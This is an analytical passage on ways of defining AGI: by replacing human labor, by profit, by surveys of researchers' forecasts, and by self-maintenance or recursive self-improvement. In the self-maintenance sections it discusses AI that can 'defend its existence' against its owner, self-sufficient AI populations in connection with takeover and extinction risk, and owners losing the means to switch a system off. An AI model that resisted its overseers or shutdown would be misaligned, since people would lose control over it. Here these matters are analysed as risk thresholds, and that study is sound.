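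The form of the added memory could matter too. If it is a file of notes that Elm searches before each answer, Hendrycks and colleagues might regard it as another contortion that covers up a weakness. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest and because people will use the whole system. But they also note that a history test with Internet access measures search ability rather than memory. They leave it to each test's designers to decide whether to allow tools, so the verdict on Elm would depend on whether the evaluator lets it open the file.

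## Defining AGI by the ability to replace human labor

Under economic definitions, a system is AGI if it can take over the work people do for pay or, in some versions, once it has done so. The cognitive definitions don't require a system to be of any use to an employer.

### Six definitions, from lenient to strict

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford University, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass it, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson proposed measuring the field's progress by the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Because the test requires only acceptable work, a machine can pass at a job even if it is slower or more expensive than a person and nobody hires it.

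OpenAI's charter raises the standard from acceptable to better than human, but only for "most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suppose an economy has 60 people in manual and care jobs who earn $30,000 each, and 40 people in desk jobs who earn $90,000 each. A system that outperforms people at all the desk work and nothing else covers 40% of the workers but two-thirds of the wages. It would be AGI under the charter if "most" is measured by wages but not if it is measured by workers. Because "outperform" describes ability, the charter seems to concern feasibility, though the text doesn't settle this either.

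AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, uses two stricter definitions. *High-level machine intelligence* is AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do the work better and more cheaply than people. The first definition is about tasks, such as drafting a lease, while the second is about whole occupations, such as being a lawyer. Both concern feasibility, so labor would count as fully automated once people knew how to build a machine for every occupation, even if humans still did all the work.

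Replacement AI, from the list by Hendrycks and colleagues, is a slightly looser definition because it requires AI to do "almost all" tasks instead of every one. But it is also stricter, because it explicitly includes physical tasks and requires that human labor become obsolete.

The threshold of $100 billion in profit is hard to place in this order because its unit is money. METR traces it to a December 2024 press report about Microsoft and OpenAI (a later section covers their contract). Profit requires paying customers, so the threshold is a test of adoption. A test of whether a system *could* earn that much would require a sales forecast. The 10% growth test, which METR attributes to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, is also about adoption.

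| Definition | Unit | Standard | Feasibility or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Job | Acceptable work; the share of jobs measures progress | Feasibility |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Better than people at most of it | Probably feasibility |
| High-level machine intelligence | Task | Better and cheaper at every task | Feasibility |
| Full automation of labor | Occupation | Better and cheaper in every occupation | Feasibility |
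| Replacement AI | Task, physical tasks included | Better and cheaper at almost all, with human labor obsolete | Both |
| Profit threshold | Dollars | $100 billion | Adoption |

### Why use jobs as the test

An exam covers only what its designers thought to include, and a developer can train a system to pass it without making the system much good at anything else. The job of office manager, by contrast, grew out of what offices needed, and doing it for a month takes memory, tact, planning and the ability to learn new accounting software when the old package is replaced. An employer would notice within days that Elm forgets everything overnight, and wouldn't need to know CHC theory to do so. Training a system specifically for this test doesn't undermine the result, because the system has to learn the whole job to pass.

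Work is also where most people will feel the effects of AI. A finance ministry planning for unemployment would learn much more from a list of occupations that machines could take over than from a model's score of 57% on a battery of cognitive tests. The list would show which workers are exposed, though not how many of them will lose their jobs.

Researchers can collect this kind of evidence before anybody loses a job. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of occupations and their tasks, and gathered over 60,000 evaluations of AI performance from experienced workers. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded about 60% of the time at tasks that take a person roughly an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the rate was above 70%. If the trend continues,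 Mertens and colleagues expect models to complete most text-based tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" 88 to 97% of the time by 2030.

That standard is close to Nilsson's acceptable work and well short of "better and more cheaply". The tasks are also limited to ones a language model could at least attempt, which excludes much of what people do all day. And a model can be good at most of the tasks in a job and still be some way from being able to do the whole job. Suppose a day's work consists of ten tasks, and failing one doesn't affect the others. A system that succeeds at 70% of tasks gets through about 3% of days without a failure. At 88% it gets through 28%, and at 97% about 74%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real failures come in clusters, colleagues catch some of them, and human workers fail at tasks too.

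*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* considers the claim that today's systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It concludes that this claim can't be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI has substituted for labor. That is right if "substituted" means that firms have replaced people with AI, but if AI only has to be able to replace them, then evaluations like those by Mertens and colleagues already count as evidence, though not yet as proof.

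A more serious problem with using jobs as the test is that replacing a worker doesn't always take intelligence. Automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators, and electric streetlights replaced lamplighters. Firms often automate by reorganizing work so that it no longer needs the abilities a person brought to it. The disappearance of one occupation is therefore weak evidence that its replacement is intelligent. Replacing workers in all occupations would be better evidence, since it is hard to see how anyone could redesign every job for simple machines.

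The list of jobs also changes. In the economy of 100 workers above, suppose firms do give all the desk work to the system, and the 40 desk workers retrain as nurses and electricians. People are then paid only for work the system can't do, so the share of human work it can do, measured by wages, falls from two-thirds to zero, even though the system is as capable as before. To avoid this, Nilsson's test and OpenAI's charter both need a fixed list of jobs from a stated year. With the jobs of 2018, when OpenAI published the charter, the system's share would stay at two-thirds.

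### Narrow products with large profits

Hendrycks and colleagues' iPhone example refutes the $100 billion profit threshold, and a higher threshold would only select for more popular products. Narrow AI could also pass, since a system that only chose which advertisements to show might earn its owner that much. The threshold also needs a time period, because a product with a steady profit of $5 billion a year would reach it in 20 years without improving.

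A profit threshold can also exclude a system that is able to replace human labor, because profit depends on pricing and competition as well as ability. A laboratory that built a system able to do every job and then gave it away would make no profit from selling it. If two companies launched equally able systems in the same week, competition might push the price down to the cost of computing.

The profit threshold has some appeal for investors, because accountants can audit profit and an investor who was promised a return cares more about the money than about a system's working memory. Counting only profit that a single system earns across many unrelated industries would exclude the iPhone, but it would do so by requiring breadth, and the dollar figure would add little.

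A version of the same objection applies to full automation of labor, which otherwise looks much more demanding. The condition is that machines *could be built* for any occupation, but they need not be the same machine. If engineers could build one machine to drive trucks, another to audit accounts and thousands more, each able to do only its own job, labor would be fully automatable without any general system. Nilsson saw this possibility and argued for reaching his goal with general systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than with a collection of special-purpose programs. Adding the words "one system" to the definition would meet the objection but make the condition harder to satisfy. OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems" and is open to the same reading.

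### How a price change can reverse the verdict

Three of the six definitions require machines to be cheaper than people, so their verdicts can change with prices, as Cedar's did. Wages matter as much as the cost of running the system. Hazel, another hypothetical system, reviews insurance claims and makes fewer mistakes than any human clerk. It needs *c* hours of computing per claim at a price of *p* dollars an hour. A clerk needs *t* hours per claim at a wage of *w* dollars an hour. Hazel is cheaper if

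*c* × *p* < *t* × *w*.

Let Hazel use 4 hours of computing per claim, spread over several processors, and let the clerk take half an hour.

| Situation | Wage per hour | Computing per hour | Clerk's cost per claim | Hazel's cost per claim | Better and cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $30 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $12.00 | Yes |
| Only the wage falls | $20 | $3.00 | $10.00 | $12.00 | No |
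| Only computing gets dearer | $30 | $4.50 | $15.00 | $18.00 | No |
| Both rise by half | $45 | $4.50 | $22.50 | $18.00 | Yes |

Hazel is the same program in every row. At the original computing price, it meets the cost condition only when the wage is above $24 an hour, so it could be better and cheaper than a clerk in Zurich but more expensive than an equally good clerk in Manila. A definition with a cost condition therefore has to specify whose wages count.

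Using Hazel might also change the prices of labor and computing. If insurers replaced many clerks with Hazel, clerks looking for work might accept less than $24 an hour, which would make them cheaper than Hazel again. Rising demand for computing could also make clerks the cheaper option. Suppose a drug company finds it can earn $10 from every hour of computing, and its orders drive the price up to that level. Each claim would then cost $40 on Hazel, and insurers would go back to clerks, even though Hazel still does better work. Machines might therefore not be cheaper than people at some tasks because they had become so valuable at others. How long that lasted would depend on how quickly chipmakers could expand supply. METR considers it a crucial open question whether demand for human labor could survive a plentiful supply of AGI "workers".

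Wages and computing prices affect whether Hazel *could* review claims more cheaply than a clerk just as much as they affect whether it does. The usual defense of economic definitions, that they should count feasibility rather than adoption, therefore doesn't help here.

One way to stop the verdict from changing with prices is to drop the cost condition, as Nilsson and OpenAI's charter do. Another is to fix wages and computing prices at, for example, their 2026 levels, but over the years the definition would have less and less to do with what employers choose. An advocate could also accept the instability. Somebody who forecasts unemployment wants the verdict to change with prices, because a system that costs $1,000 an hour will replace very few clerks. This argument is a good defense of "better and cheaper" as a test of replacement, but it gives little support for using the result to say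 how intelligent a system is. That is a reason to give the economic condition a separate name, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

### Physical work, law and custom

A system that outperformed people at every desk job would not be high-level machine intelligence if it couldn't do a physical task such as unblocking a drain. This failure would also rule out full automation of labor and, if there were enough such tasks, Replacement AI. It would only lower the share of jobs the system can do on Nilsson's test. Whether the system met the definition in OpenAI's charter would depend on how one counts "most". The failure would not affect the profit threshold.

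The objection is that being unable to do physical work doesn't make a system less intelligent, just as losing the use of her arms doesn't make a physicist less intelligent. METR responds by limiting its definition to non-physical work. This avoids robotics, but some jobs are hard to classify because they combine both kinds of work. A surgeon both diagnoses and operates. A civil engineer spends most days at a desk and some on site, where she notices things that weren't in the drawings. One can split occupations into tasks and leave out the physical ones, but the remaining tasks may not make up a job that anyone could hire a system to do.

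A system able to do all desk work, including engineering, might soon design robots to do the physical work. METR lists general-purpose robotics among the things AGI might lead to. This prediction may well be true, but people can only test it if the definition of AGI leaves robots out. If a system must have capable robots to count as AGI, then "AGI will have capable robots" is true by definition and gives no information about how long the robots will take to develop.

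Law and custom create a different difficulty, because they can stop a capable system from replacing workers. Suppose a country requires a licensed human architect to draw and sign every building plan. A system that designed better buildings than any architect would replace none of them there and might earn very little. The law would therefore count against calling the system AGI under the profit threshold or Nadella's growth test. The system also wouldn't qualify as Replacement AI, since architects' labor would not be obsolete. But the law wouldn't matter for Nilsson's test or either of the definitions used by AI Impacts, because those concern what machines can do. The reply that feasibility should count works well here, and it follows the principle DeepMind's researchers adopted for cognitive definitions, that a system should be judged by its potential and not its deployment.

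A definition that covers *every* occupation would be impossible to meet if even one job required being human, as serving on a jury or playing professional football does. The AI researchers whose forecasts appear below were told to ignore any aspect of a job for which being human is an advantage in itself, and to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether it would be adopted. This resolves the case of the juror, but it is less clear how to treat a nurse whose patients are calmer because a person is in the room. One could call this a custom that may fade or a part of the job that a machine can't do, and the date of full automation might depend on the choice.

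### What the AI Impacts surveys found

In four surveys since 2016, AI Impacts has put both of its definitions to researchers who publish in leading AI venues. It published the latest results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence and others full automation of labor. One version of the question gives a probability, such as 50%, and asks for the year by which the milestone will be feasible with that probability, while the other gives a year and asks for the probability.

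| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

For the earlier surveys, the analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the resulting probabilities, and took the date at which the average reached 50%. People often call these dates medians, but they aren't the middle respondent's answer. If half the respondents gave a 90% chance of success by 2047 and the other half gave 10%, the average would be 50%, even though no respondent gave that probability. The dates are also conditional on scientific work continuing without major disruption.

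*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 10% chance that all occupations could be automated by 2037.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the latest survey, describes the sample. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 e-mail addresses of researchers who had published in any of six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, and removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less in such venues. The answers date from December 2024, so they were more than 18 months old when they were published and do not account for anything models have done since.

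The last column of the table is puzzling because the date for full automation of labor comes 56 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what is left of any occupation for people to do, so the two dates should be close together. If anything, full automation of labor should come first, since separate narrow machines would be enough for it. The gap has been shrinking, but the question about occupations has produced later dates in every survey, including the first, where AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes them as "strikingly later".

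Portfolio reports that the survey team considers the reason for the gap unclear but thinks differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. "Every task" may make respondents think of short, well-specified jobs like those in a benchmark, whereas "every occupation" may make them think of surgeons, teachers and plumbers, who have wider responsibilities and deal with difficult customers. Respondents may also take "full automation of labor" to mean that machines have actually replaced workers, although AI Impacts' definition requires only that such machines could be built. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If some respondents made the same mistake, the date of 2098 is partly a forecast of how long firms and governments will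 take to deploy the machines.

General carelessness is a less likely explanation. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods notes that four differently worded questions about human extinction or similar outcomes got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% on most and 10% on one. People who give small probabilities tend to choose round numbers like 5%, which makes agreement more likely, but the similarity still suggests that the choice between tasks and occupations has an effect of its own.

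The choice of which date to report therefore matters. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, finds that the press and other commentators have reported the earlier date, for all tasks, far more widely, even though the survey reports gave both dates equal prominence. The reanalysis pools the answers to the two questions, fits more flexible curves and uses the median instead of the average, which gives a 50% date of 2073. Pooling makes sense if the two questions mean the same thing and the gap between the answers is noise. If one group was forecasting what machines could do and the other what the economy would do with them, 2073 combines answers to different questions and shouldn't serve as a forecast of either.

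The most distant dates in these forecasts deserve even less trust. With the older method, the reanalysis gives 2843 as the year by which full automation of labor is 80% likely. That date probably reflects the shape of the fitted curve more than anyone's opinion about when full automation will happen.

Readers can't tell from the label alone which question a forecaster answered. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports a forecast for "HLMI", with a median of 2030, but there the term means human-level machine intelligence, defined as AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task. That definition has no cost condition and excludes physical work such as plumbing. The participants also differed, so optimism about AI alone can't explain the 12-year gap between 2030 and 2042.

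A replacement test for one occupation avoids many of these difficulties. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Superhuman AI Researcher" for roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The test doesn't require robots that can do manual work such as plumbing, or a rule for weighting occupations against each other. It still depends on what an employer would prefer, and so perhaps on prices, but a company could answer the question without firing anybody. Lifland and colleagues all think this point will probably come in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That is seven decades before the survey's date for all occupations, but the two forecasts are compatible because a company could automate AI research long before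 anyone could automate nursing.

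## Defining AGI by self-maintenance or self-improvement

If a company could fire all its AI researchers without falling behind, it would have a system that can build its own successors. Some people think the arrival of such a system matters more than any test score, while others care more about whether a system can keep itself running without people. Writers often conflate these two abilities, but a system can have either one alone.

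Two more hypothetical systems, Juniper and Larch, each have only one of the two abilities, self-maintenance and self-improvement. Juniper keeps the books of small firms. It earns $5,000 a month, spends $3,000 of that on rented servers, and moves to another hosting company when its current one closes. After ten years without help, it is exactly as good at bookkeeping as when it started. Larch designs AI systems much better than itself without help from human researchers. But it runs in one building, its owner pays the electricity bill, and an engineer can switch it off at any time.

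"Self-improvement" is a loose name for what Larch does, because Larch itself may never change. Only the systems that come after it are better.

### The conditions for Self-Sustaining AI

Hendrycks and colleagues define Self-Sustaining AI as AI that can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence. They don't provide tests for these conditions, and all three are open to interpretation.

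No test can last forever, so an evaluator would have to judge whether a system can run indefinitely by how it handles problems. If Juniper has lasted ten years only because nothing went wrong, that is weak evidence that it will last another ten. Recovering from a failed disk and the loss of its largest customer would be better evidence.

Acquiring resources could mean buying them. Juniper pays for its servers out of its earnings, much as most people pay for food that somebody else grew, and in everyday speech it supports itself. But it would soon stop running if nobody would hire it or sell to it. The definition leaves open whether a system that depends on trade with people counts.

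Defending its existence could refer to an ability or a disposition. Suppose developers train a system to let its owner switch it off, although it knows enough about computer security to prevent this. It has the ability to defend itself but not the disposition. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that staying in operation or gaining resources can help a system reach other goals, but they deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power or resist intervention. Hendrycks and colleagues describe what the system *can* do, so they seem to mean the ability. That is the better reading, because if AGI required the disposition, a developer could keep any system from counting as AGI by making it obedient, however intelligent it was.

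The kind of threat a system can withstand also matters. Most owners would be glad if a system kept backups and shut out thieves. Resisting the owner is much more serious, because people then lose control of the system. A definition meant to mark that loss of control should therefore require that the system be able to resist the people in charge of it.

### Whether it must run its own hardware supply

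If everyone vanished, Juniper would stop once the power stations failed. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, METR's Ajeya Cotra proposes a milestone that rules out this dependence. The milestone is a population of AI systems that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The population includes its chips, its power supply, the industry that produces both, and the robots that maintain that industry.

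She prefers this milestone to "AGI", which she finds too vague to argue about. To meet it, the systems would have to repair buildings and power lines, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. They could start by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same machines, but those gains would run out and they would have to build more machines. Over time they would also need new science to get around shortages.

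Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, uses a similar test to define AGI itself. Coinlive reports that he defines it as AI powerful enough to continue civilization independently if all humans disappeared and it had robot bodies. Buterin's test assumes the robot bodies, while Cotra's counts only what companies have already built. If a system had the knowledge and skill to run every mine and chip factory, but people still ran them all, Buterin could call it AGI, but it would not meet Cotra's milestone.

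Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations as soon as AI can do the work, and thinks that anyone who expects otherwise has a real disagreement with her about the future. This is a good reason to use the milestone in forecasts, but the classification of an AI system shouldn't have to wait for physical construction.

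Whether a definition should include the hardware supply depends on which risk one is worried about. Cotra wants to forecast AI takeover, and her milestone of self-sufficiency is closely connected to human extinction, because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. But she accepts that AIs could take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work. For that risk, a definition that requires AIs to run mines and chip factories would be met too late to be useful as a warning.

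In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Most of the disagreement is about the physical world. Lee thinks that today's robots are far from matching the human hand, and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is of little use even if it can do the job. Six years earlier, he had written that sidewalk delivery robots, which already worked well, seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Cotra suspects that poor control software holds humanoid robots back more than poor bodies do, so better AI would make existing designs useful.

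They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on such work, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

Lee accepts that an AI could make all the high-level decisions for a society, directing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people. (He thinks it would need tens of millions of them.) If AGI meant self-sufficient AI, such a system could run a society for ten years without being AGI, which is a strong reason not to define general intelligence by self-sufficiency.

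### Autonomy as a part of AGI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, requires much less than self-sufficiency. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* describes AGI as the intersection of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Its chapter "What are AGI and superintelligence?" defines "full" AGI as a system that autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. A system that does most tasks as well as an expert but has limited autonomy ranks one grade lower.

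Aguirre includes autonomy because only people have so far combined all three properties. In an interview summarized by TWiT, he said today's AI systems mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something". His essay favors what he calls Tool AI, which would be broadly competent but remain under guaranteed control. If AGI is dangerous because it combines these properties, naming autonomy in the definition identifies a property developers could leave out while keeping much of the benefit.

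*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* instead defines AGI by measurable task performance "rather than autonomous goal-pursuit". DeepMind's framework likewise rates autonomy on a separate scale. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that strongly self-modifying agents become less useful as they become easier to build, and that they would probably emerge after general capabilities had reached a superintelligent level. If he is right, a definition of AGI that required self-modification would place AGI after superintelligence.

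Part of this dispute comes from two meanings of "autonomy". Finishing a month-long project without help is an ability, and developers can test it before release. Acting without supervision also depends on permission. A hospital might let a system book appointments but not prescribe drugs, even if it would prescribe well. Aguirre writes that full AGI works with no *needed* help or oversight, which suggests he means the ability, at least in part. It seems right to include that ability in a capability-based definition, and the AGI Score already covers some of it through planning and memory. The definition should leave out permission, just as it should leave out the product settings discussed earlier.

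### From Good's argument to Recursive AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes and disputes this passage.

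The conclusion requires a further assumption about the size and speed of the improvements. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, its successor scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120. The gains could also stay the same size but each take twice as long as the last.

Recursive AI needs less ability than Good's machine because it only has to conduct all of AI research and development without human input and produce markedly better systems. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't specify a pace, so Larch would still count as Recursive AI if it took 40 years to build a system that a human team could build in one.

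Cotra addresses pace in a later post in Planned Obsolescence by comparing how a field's output would change if it lost its people or its machines. A field reaches *adequacy* when machines can make at least some progress without people. Farming has never reached it, since tractors don't plow on their own. A field reaches *parity* when losing the machines would slow the work more than losing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would speed up the work, as it now does in chess.

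Suppose a laboratory makes 10 units of progress a year, and would make 4 without its people or 3 without its AI. Losing the people would cut its output by 60% and losing the AI would cut it by 70%, so it has reached parity. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and AI make each other more productive. The laboratory still wouldn't meet the definition of "full automation of AI R&D" that Cotra used earlier in the year, which requires that the leading company's progress would slow by less than 25% if it fired all its technical staff. She says that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

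Recursive AI is closest to adequacy, provided the successors it builds are markedly better. Cotra doubts that anyone will easily notice when AI research reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research over to AI that could barely do it.

She applies the same three thresholds separately to AI *production*, which covers chips, factories and power plants. Her self-sufficient population requires at least adequacy in production, while Recursive AI requires adequacy only in research. She expects AI to reach adequacy in research within a couple of years and in production later. During the gap, AI might do research better than any person but still need people to run the power plants.

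### Automation, acceleration and explosion

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different things, so Cunningham and colleagues focus on self-sustaining acceleration, which they distinguish from two ideas that people often confuse with it.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R&D automatability | AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at an equal cost |
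| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to make progress in AI speed up, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor and computing |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in a finite time |

R&D automatability is closest to Recursive AI, but it adds a cost condition, so whether a system qualifies can change with wages and computing prices. It doesn't require companies to have replaced anyone.

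AI research could be fully automated without accelerating. If ideas become harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, each year brings less progress than the last. Research could also accelerate while people still do part of the work, for example if a laboratory keeps the same 100 researchers for years and each generation of AI makes them more productive.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

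In the basic model, *A* is algorithmic efficiency. If developers find a way to reach the same ability with half the computing, *A* has doubled. Ȧ is the amount that research adds to *A* per year. *C* is the capability of AI systems, which depends on *A* and on the computing available for training. An elasticity, written ε(*Y*,*X*), is the percentage change in *Y* when *X* rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. With human labor and computing held fixed, progress in *A* accelerates if

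ε(Ȧ,*A*) + ε(Ȧ,*C*) × ε(*C*,*A*) > 1.

The elasticity ε(Ȧ,*A*) measures the direct effect of past progress on new discoveries. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1, because ideas become harder to find. The product measures the feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. If the sum is 1, doubling *A* doubles the yearly addition to it, so the growth rate stays the same. If the sum is above 1, the growth rate rises as *A* grows.

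To estimate these quantities, Cunningham and colleagues introduce *R*, the total research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and computing for experiments. The loop then runs from capability to research effort and from research effort to discoveries, and the condition becomes

[ε(Ȧ,*R*) / (1 − ε(Ȧ,*A*))] × ε(*R*,*C*) × ε(*C*,*A*) > 1.

Under steady growth, the fraction in brackets equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the fraction 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and define *C* as the exponential of the index. This makes ε(*C*,*A*) about 6.5, so ε(*R*,*C*) has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

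The condition requires one more point on the index to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic, which makes both, would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The best available estimate is a productivity gain of about 9% per index point. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain, and the index has risen 16 points since February 2025. A gain of 9% per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. Meeting the condition would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same rise. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the effect per point to be increasing.

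The table below uses their estimate for a case below the threshold and a hypothetical value of 0.20 for a case above it. Both values of 0.50 are illustrative and were chosen to make the fraction in brackets equal 1.

| Quantity | Below | Above |
|---|---|---|
| Past progress on discoveries, ε(Ȧ,*A*) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Research effort on discoveries, ε(Ȧ,*R*) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Capability on research effort, ε(*R*,*C*) | 0.09 | 0.20 |
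| Efficiency on capability, ε(*C*,*A*) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Feedback loop (product of the last three) | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Sum of the loop and ε(Ȧ,*A*) | 0.79 | 1.15 |
| Yearly growth in *A* at the start | 3.0 times | 3.0 times |
| Yearly growth once *A* has doubled | 2.6 times | 3.4 times |

In both cases, AI helps to improve AI and *A* keeps growing. But if the laboratory stops adding people and computers, progress slows down below the threshold and speeds up above it.

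If the sum stayed at 1.15, *A* would reach infinity after about six years, which is the mathematical form of the intelligence explosion. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the elasticities would have to fall at some point, and nobody knows how far AI would have come by then. For example, if training a model has two steps that cost the same and AI can improve only one of them, reducing the cost of that step to zero would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

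The 15% threshold is uncertain. One listed estimate has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year across all of AI development, rather than threefold. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If research effort has instead been growing ninefold a year, the threshold rises to about 31%. The calculation shows what to measure, but it can't yet establish whether AI progress has become self-sustaining.

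### Why these thresholds matter

The best argument for defining AGI in one of these ways is that human control or the pace of progress could change most at these points, whereas nothing in particular happens when a system's AGI Score rises from 97% to 100%. An owner loses the usual means of stopping a system if it no longer needs the owner's money, servers or consent. Once AI can do all of AI research, the number of human researchers no longer limits progress, and perhaps nobody in the laboratory will understand each new system before the next one arrives.

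*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats AI's acceleration of AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. Cunningham and colleagues write that a self-sustaining acceleration could, among other effects, leave less time to put safeguards in place and turn a small technical lead between companies or countries into a large difference in power. A government that could have only one early warning might well prefer one of these thresholds to a cognitive test.

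Vivid definitions also expose disagreements. Cotra observes that people who expect very different futures can agree on a definition worded with phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all". She forecasts self-sufficient AI within ten years, and expects many people who say AGI is already here to find that forecast absurd.

### Objections

These arguments show that the thresholds are important, but not that they measure general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. An AI that was very good at making training cheaper could set off an acceleration in AI progress and still be unable to follow a film or manage a shop.

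Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on one more term in the model, which measures how the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities changes as the algorithms improve. If this term is −0.3, the sum of 1.15 in the table falls to 0.85, so algorithms accelerate but broad capabilities don't. Narrow progress might still improve broad capabilities, for example if the system discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Recursive AI is harder for a narrow system to reach, because doing *all* of AI research includes choosing problems and judging which results matter, but Recursive AI still doesn't require most of the abilities in the AGI Score.

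The thresholds also exclude nearly all people. A history teacher with a full range of cognitive abilities can't train a language model, and nobody can run a chip industry alone. Aguirre acknowledges that no human meets his standard for full AGI, which he compares to a large group of top experts combined. Using humanity as a whole as the comparison, since it does maintain itself and build AI, would make general intelligence a property of a civilization that no individual person has. Persistence also doesn't require much intelligence, since dandelions spread, gather what they need and survive most attempts to get rid of them.

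Whether a system meets the definition can also depend on how much computing is available. Larch might design an excellent successor, but it won't be built if Larch's owner won't pay for the training run. More efficient algorithms may not make up for the shortage. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*,*T*) × *T*, where *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *T* is the computing used for training. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising *A* further does nothing. They add that researchers with limited computing might look for algorithms suited to that limit, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

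AI progress could accelerate without AI doing any research, if better AI earns more money and that money buys more chips. A definition of AGI based on accelerating progress would then depend on sales and chip production, and systems that had never improved an algorithm might meet it.

Whether AI meets a definition of this kind also depends on institutions. AI Futures Project defines an "Automated Coder" as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Two companies with the same model could choose differently if one had better engineers. Politics can also limit the supply of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026. If AGI meant self-sustaining acceleration, local decisions to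 block data centers could postpone it without changing what any AI system can do.

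## Whether misuse risks belong in the definition

A system can meet the definition of Pandemic AI or Cyberwarfare AI without harming anyone, because both definitions describe abilities. Misuse also requires a person who wants to do harm, gains access to the system and gets past its safeguards.

### Ability, safeguards, access and intent

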